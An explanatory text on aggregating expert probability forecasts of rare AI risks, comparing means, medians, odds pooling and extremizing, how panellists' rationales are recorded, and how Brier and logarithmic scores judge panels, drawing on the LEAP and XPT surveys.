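Real surveys can be this lopsided. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some of the researchers estimated the chance that every occupation could be automated within ten years. Their median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%. A minister who saw only the median wouldn't guess that about one in seven of them had given a chance of 10% or more. For twenty years, the median was 2% and the mean was 12%.

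With rare events, the high answers may also be the informed ones. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of forecasting the next 20 tosses of a coin. Someone who knows nothing special about the coin gives every sequence a chance of about one in a million. Someone who gives one particular sequence a 10% chance is claiming to know something remarkable and needs far more evidence to justify that number, even though it looks more moderate.

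### When losses scale with probability

The essay argues for averaging probabilities, partly because they are the right scale for making decisions. An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, so the five panellists' answers imply expected losses of £10 million, £50 million, £100 million, £500 million and £3 billion. If the minister believes that one of the five is right but has no idea which, the loss to plan for is the average of these, £732 million. This equals the mean probability, 7.3%, multiplied by the £10 billion of damage. Using the median probability, 1%, gives only £100 million.

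But 82% of the £732 million comes from one panellist. If her answer was careless, the minister is about to spend £300 million because of it. A commenter on the essay gives the example of ten people estimating their chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying.

A reply to that comment uses the same ten numbers for a different question, the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. This time the mean is much better than the median, though still too low. A trimmed mean would discard the tenth person's answer in both the lottery and the virus examples.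 Any formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same result for both questions, so the organiser has to find out why the tenth person disagrees.

A larger panel reduces the effect of one extreme answer on the mean but doesn't eliminate it. One person can move the mean of *n* answers by at most 100/*n* percentage points, which is less than 0.4 points on a panel of 272. But if everyone else said 0.1%, a single answer of 100% would still raise the mean to almost 0.5%.

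When panellists forecast dates instead of probabilities, the mean can be absurd. Adamczewski reports that other researchers in the same survey estimated the number of years until there would be a 10% chance that all occupations were fully automated. The median was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000.

### Averaging the odds

In the geometric mean of odds, a drop from 0.1% to 0.01% counts about as much as a drop from 1% to 0.1%. That makes sense if panellists who give tiny probabilities have good reasons for them, but less sense if they picked the smallest number the form allowed, as some people in the XPT's public survey did.

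The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five panellists learn of an intercepted message that leads each of them to multiply her odds by five. The geometric mean of their new odds gives a probability of 7.5%, the same as multiplying the original aggregate's odds by five. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 19% by the first method and 28% by the second. The median gives 4.8% either way.

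A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, whatever the other panellists answer. Adamczewski couldn't use the rule on the AI researchers' answers because so many were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. An organiser can replace each zero with a small number, but the aggregate then depends on the number chosen. If the panellist with the lowest answer had written 0%, counting it as 0.1% would give an aggregate of 1.6%, and counting it as one in a million would give 0.4%.

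Adamczewski chose the median, largely for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He reports "very low" confidence that this improves on earlier analyses, which used the mean.

### Extremizing

None of these four rules can produce an aggregate more confident than the most confident panellist, even when the panel's combined evidence justifies one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains when it does, using a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster who has seen it land heads once should give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. If two forecasters say 2/3 because they watched the same toss, the right aggregate is 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the right aggregate is 3/4.

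Extremizing is meant to correct for this by pushing the aggregate away from 50%. A common formula turns an aggregate *p* into *p*^*a*/(*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*), which raises its odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2, an aggregate of 70% becomes 84%.

Extremizing has worked on ordinary political questions, though the gain can be small. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) combined the beliefs of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project on 113 geopolitical questions. They measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The simple mean scored 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the answers lowered the error to 0.249, and then giving more weight to people with better records lowered it to 0.217. Extremizing with *a* = 2 lowered it further to 0.210 and accounted for about a tenth of the total improvement.

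Another argument for extremizing is that the end-of-scale effect, which pushes low answers up and high ones down, pulls a panel's mean towards 50%. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), the median avoids this effect. But it still doesn't combine separate pieces of evidence. If several forecasters each have different grounds for saying 90%, their median is 90% even though the right answer is higher.

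Extremizing is risky near zero because a small change in *a* can greatly change the result. Raising *a* from 1.5 to 2.5 moves the extremized value of a 70% aggregate from 78% to 89%. The same change moves the extremized value of the invented panel's 1.6% from 0.2% to 0.003%, a factor of about 60. An organiser would need a record of many similar questions to choose *a* well, and no such record exists for rare catastrophes.

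Pushing an aggregate towards zero may also move it in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, point out that moving an aggregate away from 50% is right only if the event's base rate is 50%. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% means the forecasters have seen signs of rain. The correction should therefore raise the 30%, but moving it away from 50% would lower it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) likewise pushes the average away from the prior, the probability someone would give before seeing any of the panellists' evidence.

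For rare events, the mistake can be very large. Suppose the prior for a catastrophe is 0.1%, and two panellists with completely separate evidence each arrive at 1%. Each panellist's evidence multiplies the odds by about ten, so together the evidence should raise the probability to about 9%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 would instead reduce 1% to 0.01%, too low by a factor of more than 900.

The prior for a theft of model weights is in dispute. Laplace's rule gave anything from 11% to 50% over four years. If the prior is 11%, the panel's 1.6% reflects evidence against a theft and extremizing should lower it, but if the prior is 0.1%, extremizing should raise it. Panellists who have spent an afternoon sharing what they know also have less separate evidence to combine, so there is less reason to extremize. For a rare event, it is safer to publish the unadjusted aggregate.

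### Medians that don't add up

If a panel has an odd number of members, its median for an event and its median for the event not happening always add up to 100%. With three or more possible outcomes, this can fail. Suppose three panellists assume that a foreign state gets the weights and estimate how it does so:

| | Hacking | Insider | Public leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
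| Panellist B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Panellist C | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |

Each panellist's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 70%, because each column's median leaves out the person most worried about that route. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If each panellist ruled out a different route and split her probability evenly between the other two, all three medians would be 50%, for a total of 150%. The geometric mean of odds doesn't guarantee a total of 100% either. For the answers in the table, it gives 26%, 39% and 26%, which add up to 91%.

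The organiser could scale the medians up so that they add up to 100%, which would turn the 20% for hacking into 29%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to this kind of adjustment because the answer to one question then depends on which others the organiser asked. With the same panel and the same beliefs, the result for hacking would be 20% if the organiser asked only about hacking and 29% if the organiser asked about all three routes.

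When each panellist divides 100% among several outcomes, the means add up to 100%, but the medians may not. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report means for the two LEAP questions of this kind, though they report medians for most questions. One of the two was about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. When LEAP repeated it in February 2026, the experts' medians were about 24%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 94%. These figures are predicted shares of panellists rather than probabilities, but shares must also add up to 100%.

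Medians can also go wrong when an analyst multiplies them. Here three panellists estimate the steps of a theft, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| | A state makes a serious attempt | It gets in | It copies out the file | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Panellist B | 50% | 90% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Panellist C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
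| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4.5% |

All three panellists think the chance of a theft is 4.5%, but multiplying the median estimates for the three steps gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is nearly three times as high. Using the mean or the geometric mean of odds gives the same result, because both are also 50% for each step. The organiser should therefore multiply the steps within each panellist's own chain before combining the panellists' answers.

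Analysts estimate the risk of terrorist attacks by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, notes that experts may be uncertain about different parts of this formula and still reach much the same conclusion. Conversely, a panel's median for each factor can look reasonable even when its members sharply disagree about the final risk.

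### Pooled distributions and LEAP's split

Many of LEAP's questions are about quantities, such as the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Panellists usually give three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being below. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three values, then mix the curves into a pooled distribution. If survey weights are ignored, drawing an outcome from the pooled distribution is equivalent to picking a panellist at random and drawing an outcome from that panellist's curve.

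The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%. The middle half of the pooled distribution was wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%, because it includes each expert's own uncertainty as well as the differences between experts.

The variance of a pooled distribution, a measure of its spread, has two parts. The part within forecasters is the average of the panellists' own variances, and the part between forecasters is the variance of their expected values. Suppose one panellist expects 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance within them is 5², or 25. Both expected values are 10 points from the overall average of 20%, so the variance between them is 10², or 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the total variance.

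Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation and individual forecasters' own uncertainty for 49%. Disagreement accounted for 59% on the question about AI-discovered drugs' share of 2027 sales of newly approved drugs, and 47% on the one about work hours in 2030. Someone who consulted only one expert would typically miss about half the variation in the panel's beliefs, even if that expert was candid about her own uncertainty.

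These methods are less useful for catastrophes because the rarest outcomes are in the tails, where Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution may be unreliable. Experts gave no values below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the curve's shape beyond those points depends on the formula the analysts chose. Murphy and colleagues also note that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one.

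For a yes-or-no event, the pooled distribution has only two outcomes, and its probability of "yes" is the mean of the panellists' probabilities. The variance split also becomes misleading. The invented panel's answers range from 0.1% to 30%, but disagreement accounts for only 19% of the variance. Most of the rest is there because even a panellist who is sure the chance is 30% doesn't know whether the theft will happen. LEAP's 51% therefore doesn't measure how much experts disagree about catastrophes.

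### What to publish beside a median

The quartiles are the simplest addition. A quarter of the panellists answered at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter at or above the upper. For the invented panel, they are 0.5% and 5%. Adamczewski, who combined the AI researchers' answers about tasks and occupations, recommends reporting that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and that the middle half of experts ranged from 1% to 60%. He is far more confident about showing this range than about using the median.

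Quartiles can still hide a split panel. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. The median of such a panel may be a number that hardly anyone believes, and it could shift a lot if a few people joined or left, or if the mix of sectors changed. A chart of every answer would show both camps. For rare events, it should have a logarithmic scale, or 0.1% and 1% will look nearly the same.

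The organiser should also report the share of panellists whose estimates are above any threshold that matters for policy. The minister's programme is worth buying if the probability of a theft is above 3%, and two of the five panellists, or 40%, gave estimates above that. The report should state that this 40% is a share of the panel, not the probability of a theft. It shows that a substantial minority would buy the programme, which the median of 1% does not show. The organiser should fix the threshold and the main aggregation rule before seeing any answers, so that someone who wants to raise or calm fears can't choose between 1% and 7.3% afterwards.

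Publishing the individual answers without names lets readers with different stakes use their own thresholds. It also lets them calculate the mean, or multiply each panellist's probabilities for the steps, which they can't do from a list of medians.

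## How reasons are recorded with the numbers

Most organisers ask panellists for a written rationale as well as a number, because even a full list of answers doesn't show why one panellist said 0.1% and another said 30%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory, or inaccurate while being right about the main causes.

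### What a rationale is for

A rationale can show which event the panellist had in mind. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from "AI-discovered" ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), most people with high forecasts interpreted the phrase broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that narrow tools would count. Their forecasts therefore differed partly because they interpreted the phrase differently.

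Written reasons can show which evidence influenced a panellist's forecast. On AI's share of US electricity use, people with high forecasts cited huge investments in data centres, while people with low forecasts cited the permits, cooling water and transmission lines that those data centres need. If permits later become much easier to get, a reader will know which forecasts are out of date.

Panellists who give similar numbers may have opposite beliefs. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the value per employee of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that even panellists who agreed on the direction of AI's effects disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed high valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents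 to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

The reasons behind an estimate matter to a minister with £300 million to spend on preventing a theft of model weights. Suppose two panellists put the chance of a theft at 20%, but one expects hackers to do it and the other expects an employee recruited by the thieves to do it. Spending the money only on making networks harder to break into should greatly reduce the first panellist's estimate but hardly change the second's.

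### Four ways to record reasons

Most surveys record reasons as free text. This takes little work to set up and lets panellists raise points that the organiser hadn't thought of. But it's hard to interpret what they leave out. When LEAP asked whether AI would help to solve one of a set of famous mathematics problems, most people with high forecasts either didn't discuss how rarely anyone had solved one or argued that AI changed everything. A reader can't tell whether those who didn't discuss that history had rejected it as irrelevant or never thought of it.

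Every panellist fills in the same template. The following example uses the draft question about a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading American model. The panellist, her judgements and her probabilities are invented.

| Line | Her entry |
|---|---|
| The event as I read it | A state gets a copy it can run, without permission, in 2027–2030. Distillation doesn't count. |
| Base rate | No confirmed theft so far. If the record goes back thirty years, Laplace's rule gives 11%. |
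| Reasons up | Two leading companies are at or just below security level three, which doesn't keep out skilled state hackers. There are at least 38 ways to attack. The best models help with hacking, so states want them more. I triple the odds, which gives 28%. |
| Reasons down | The file is several terabytes. Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, so a stolen model soon loses its value. I cut the odds by a third, which gives about 20%. |
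| What would change my mind | If both companies pass an independent level-four test by the end of 2028, I'd say 8%. If the US government confirms that a state copied an older model, I'd say 40%. |
| Final answers | 20% that it happens, and 15% that someone publicly confirms it by the end of 2033. |

The template makes her weaker evidence easy to spot. The 38 ways to attack come from a RAND report, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A long list of possible attacks is little evidence of how many would work, so a reader might double her odds instead of tripling them, which would lower her final answer to about 15%.

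The organiser can also check the line about changing her mind against her final answer of 20%. If she thinks the companies have a 30% chance of passing the test, and would say 8% if they passed, she should say about 25% if they failed, because 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 25% is about 20%. If she would stay at 20% after they failed, her answers are inconsistent.

An event that would change her mind may not matter to anyone else on the panel. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose an "evidence ratio" to find events that matter to the panel as a whole. It is the gap between the panel's average forecast if the event happens and its average if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread of forecasts within each case. Suppose three panellists would say 6%, 8% and 10% if the companies passed the test, and 20%, 25% and 30% if they failed. The averages are 8% and 25%, a gap of 17 points. The standard deviations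 are 2 and 5 points, which average 3.5, so the ratio is 17/3.5, or about 5. The ratio would be close to zero for an irrelevant event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series.

A template also has drawbacks. A panelist who didn't start from a base rate has to make one up to fill in the box, and may then anchor on it.

Panellists can also record a probability for each step, as in the earlier four-step chain for a theft of weights. This makes the forecast easy to update. If a company halves the chance that an intruder gets the file out, a reader can change that step from 0.3 to 0.15, and the total falls from 6.5% to about 3.2%. But 0.3 is no easier to understand on its own than 6.5%, so each step needs a sentence explaining its probability.

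In an interview, the organiser can ask follow-up questions. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* records a conversation with two of its successful forecasters, Joseph Matveyenko and Chris Adams. Adams said he had sometimes misinterpreted how a question defined its metric, and had to change course on one about the US Space Force's budget after reading other people's rationales. Matveyenko said other forecasters had told him his averages of recent months weren't true base rates, and that he agreed. People rarely admit such mistakes on a survey form. Interviews take a lot of time, though, and rely on people remembering how they reached their numbers. An organiser with a large panel could interview only the people with the highest and lowest answers.

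### LEAP's 1.7 million words

LEAP asks for a free-text rationale on each of the five or six forecasting questions in a survey. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words over the first three waves. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them were longer than 100 words, compared with 47% of the superforecasters' rationales. All groups together, including about 1,400 members of the public, wrote 1.7 million words. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question, not counting any research outside the survey window.

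The institute awards prizes for the best rationales in each wave, as judged by people and language models. It keeps the criteria secret so that panellists can't tailor their rationales to them. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the judges reward insight or just length and polish.

In its overview of Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the reasons of people with high forecasts with those of people with low ones. It similarly contrasts the reasons of people who expected an early restricted release with those of people who expected a late one.

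| Question | Reasons for high forecasts | Reasons for low forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it | The main routes that don't involve AI are large risks in their own right |

| Losses from cybercrime | AI favours attackers, and old systems and human behaviour remain easy targets | None given |

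The first row suggests that some of the disagreement is about definitions. Two panellists might both expect a nuclear war that starts when an AI system misreads a radar signal. If one counts it as an AI catastrophe and the other as a nuclear one, they will give AI different shares of the risk.

Sorting reasons by forecast helps explain why the numbers differ. But it can hide the fact that people reached the same number for opposite reasons, because they end up in the same group. The institute's summaries also tend to describe support for an argument with words like "many", "several" and "a few", so readers can't tell how many experts made the argument.

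### Whether better reasons go with better forecasts

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested whether accurate forecasters explain their forecasts differently. They expected accurate forecasters to weigh opposing views instead of listing reasons for one side, and to use comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that can supply a base rate. For example, when a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which could help establish a base rate.

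Researchers trained a program on 200 rationales to detect comparison classes, and used an existing program to rate how much each writer weighed opposing views. They then averaged each forecaster's ratings and compared them with the forecaster's accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty. One study used 27,507 rationales by 485 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a 2019 tournament. The other used 69,263 rationales from four years of the Good Judgment Project. The table gives the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

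| Feature of the rationales | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Using comparison classes and weighing opposing views are each associated with between 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). In the 2019 tournament, giving more reasons for the same conclusion had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.11, about the same as writing more words (0.12). Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) had earlier linked tentative language to accuracy on the website Good Judgment Open, but the Good Judgment Project's rationales don't support using such language to identify good forecasters.

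The higher correlations in the second study may partly reflect its mix of participants, which included both untrained people working alone and superforecasters working in trained teams. These groups differed in accuracy and in how they wrote. The questions in both studies also resolved within about a year. A good comparison class is much easier to find for a missile launch than for an AI catastrophe.

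A single rationale is weak evidence of its writer's skill. Karvetski's team built a model that used all the features together to tell superforecasters' rationales from those of ordinary trained teams. Given one of each, it would rank the superforecaster's higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure may be too high, because the team tested the model on the same rationales they used to build it.

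Rewarding forecasters for good explanations had little effect on their accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on their accuracy. Trained individuals with this incentive wrote 62 words on average, compared with 46 for those without it, but their accuracy was practically the same. Teams with the incentive wrote 73 words, compared with 54 for teams without it, and were, if anything, slightly less accurate. LEAP's prizes may still be worthwhile if they make the reasons more useful to readers, but they may not improve the forecasts.

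### Reasons written after the number

A panellist may choose a number by instinct and then look for reasons to support it. The Good Judgment Project's data suggest that people are poor at reporting how they reached a forecast. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their ticks correlated at only 0.29 with what the program found in their text, and predicted accuracy less well than the program's ratings did (0.15 compared with 0.33). An organiser who wants to know whether panellists used base rates should therefore read what they wrote instead of asking them.

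It also helps to ask panelists for the base rate and the reasons on both sides before asking for their number, and to save each version with its date. Panelists may still start with a number in mind, but the saved versions make later changes visible.

The organiser can test whether a panellist's reasons support her number by showing readers the reasons without the number. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* describes a way to turn written analysis into probabilities by asking readers what probability the text implies. The average is a fair reading of the text if their answers are close together, but if the answers vary widely, the text didn't make a meaningful forecast. If the organiser shows five readers a panellist's rationale and they all guess about 5% when she wrote 0.1%, her reasons don't explain her answer.

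### Persuasive writing, lost arguments and AI drafts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose scoring a rationale by how much it improves its readers' accuracy, because readers may mistake good writing for insight. A reader's error is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is her probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rationale's score is the average reduction in this error after people read it. If a reader moves from 20% to 40% and the event happens, her error falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the rationale scores 0.28. If the event doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the rationale scores −0.12.

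Scoring rationales this way works less well for rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2%, a rationale that correctly persuades a reader to move from 1% to 2% will still lose points 98% of the time, when the catastrophe doesn't happen. Its average gain is only 0.0001, so an organiser would need a huge number of such questions to tell a good rationale from a bad one. The score is more useful for finding people whose explanations help others on short-run questions, though their explanations may help less on long-run ones.

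Summaries can lose the most valuable argument. LEAP's Wave 2 had 277 experts, so at 92 words each they would have written about 25,000 words on a single question. The institute condensed this into a page or less. An argument that only one person makes is easy to cut, even if that person is the only one who knows the field. A summary can also name the kinds of evidence and leave out the evidence itself. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* cites an analysis of Covid-19's origins by 50 superforecasters. The analysis reported that they had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but not what these were.

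The institute publishes example rationales alongside its summaries, which helps. An organiser could also count how many people made each argument, keep at least one full rationale for every distinct argument, and ask panellists whether the summary includes their main point. Publishing all the rationales without names would be even better, although a specialist's colleagues might recognise her from her examples.

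Language models make it harder to judge a panellist's thinking from a written rationale. A panellist can choose 2% and have a model write a fluent rationale for it, with a comparison class and a fair account of the opposing view. The features that Karvetski's team linked to accuracy would then reflect the model's writing ability rather than the panellist's thinking. If another language model helps to judge the prizes, it may also favour this kind of text.

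Banning panellists from using AI would be hard to enforce and would rule out sensible uses. Matveyenko, for example, used RAND's chatbot to help write code once he had chosen a forecasting method. It is more practical to ask panellists what they used AI for, and to interview a random few about their reasons. Someone who relied on a model for her reasoning will probably struggle to explain why she rejected the strongest argument against her estimate.

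### Reasons that panellists can't disclose

Some of the best-informed panellists can't write down what they know. An intelligence officer may have seen evidence of a planned theft, and an employee of an AI company may know about a weakness in its security. Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP panellists skip questions because they have inside information. People who skip questions finish early, so the institute removes participants as careless only if they are unusually fast and also average fewer than ten words per rationale.

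Skipping a question protects secret information but can bias the result. In the earlier example, five panellists answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. Suppose the two highest answers came from officials relying on secret intelligence. If they skip the question, the median falls from 1% to 0.5%, and nothing in the published reasons explains why.

Letting officials with secret information give forecasts without reasons also creates problems. Other panellists can't check an unexplained 30% forecast and may dismiss it as careless. If an official gives a harmless public reason instead, readers will judge the forecast on evidence that had little influence on it. The number itself can also reveal the secret, particularly if it jumps from 2% to 30% between two surveys.

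One partial remedy is to let panellists tick a box labelled "some of my reasons are confidential". The organiser can then publish the median with and without the people who ticked it, provided enough of them did to hide any one person's answer. On a small panel, even the number of ticks could reveal too much.

A government can instead run a separate panel whose members all have security clearance. They can discuss the secret evidence and leave a full record for officials cleared to read it. However, the public would have to trust their number without seeing the reasons, and the members might share the assumptions of the agencies they work for. A cleared reviewer from outside those agencies could read the full record and publish a short statement on whether the reasons support the number.

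Reasons can also be too dangerous to publish even if they aren't secret. A careful explanation of how a state could steal model weights might help someone do it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say it would be reckless to hold a contest on which pathogens would be easiest to edit for maximum harm, and suggest that if such contests happen at all, intelligence agencies might run them in secret. For weight theft, the public version of a rationale could give the probability that an intruder gets the weights out but omit the method.

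## How to judge a panel before the event has happened

People who forecast elections or oil prices soon find out how well they did. A panel that gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 may have to wait 24 years, and will then have only one outcome to learn from. An organiser can test the panel sooner in several ways, but each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

### Why ordinary scoring hardly works for rare events

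The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where lower is better. Researchers can use the same squared error to score rationales. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock use a version twice as large, which doesn't affect the comparisons below.

Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*. A forecaster who says *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so her expected score is

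*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster. The second is a forecaster's penalty for getting the probability wrong. It is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Now suppose the true chance is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while a complacent one says 0.1%. On average, the complacent forecaster scores worse by (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081 per question, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck. Each time the event doesn't happen, he scores better than the accurate forecaster by 0.000099. When it does happen, he scores worse by 0.0179. The difference between their scores therefore has a standard deviation of 0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.00179, which is 22 times the average gap.

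Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.00179/√*n*. The expected gap, 0.000081, equals two standard errors when *n* is about 2,000, and the accurate forecaster would then come out ahead about 98% of the time. With 100 questions, the complacent forecaster wins whenever none of the events happens, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, *n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)². The table applies it to four forecasters who are each wrong by a factor of ten. The last column uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

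| True chance | Forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 46 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,960 | 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 19,700 | 10,800 |
| 1% | 10% | 20 | 45 |

The last row is only approximate, because 20 questions with a 1% chance will usually produce no events. But a direct calculation confirms that someone who says 10% has less than a 2% chance of beating someone who correctly says 1%. So a tournament scored this way soon exposes people who exaggerate small risks but takes a very long time to expose people who underrate them, even though a minister worried about catastrophes has more need to identify the second group quickly.

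Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, she gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Under the Brier score she loses only one point. The logarithmic score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates more evenly. When the true chance is 1%, the penalty for saying 10% instead of 1% is a hundred times the penalty for saying 0.1% under the Brier score, but only five times under the logarithmic score. Even so, it takes about a thousand questions to identify the forecaster who says 0.1% as too complacent.

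Some scholars would punish underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock object that this would give forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe. They would rather get honest estimates first and then let policymakers decide how cautious to be. For example, a minister who thinks a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm can act when the probability is 1% instead of waiting for 3%, but she needs to know that 1% is what the panel believes.

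The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Two thousand questions about AI disasters in different years and countries wouldn't be independent, because a single advance in AI could raise the risk in all of them.

### Scoring panellists on near-term questions

The most common method is to score panellists on questions that resolve within a few years, assuming that those who do well on these will also do well on the distant ones. By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

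According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

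Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
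| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the four together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5, which is a reason to lean towards the experts on AI but not to ignore the superforecasters.

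The experts' lead may also come from expecting more change in their own fields than superforecasters do, which would make them more accurate only in fields that happen to move fast. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Six questions are too few to distinguish this tendency from real knowledge of AI.

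Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change scores almost perfectly on catastrophes as long as none happens, so beating it is a poor test of skill at forecasting them. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the one that extended the trend.

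The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100. Accuracy may still matter, because with 38 questions and groups this close together, much of the difference between two people's scores is luck, which would hide a modest correlation. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

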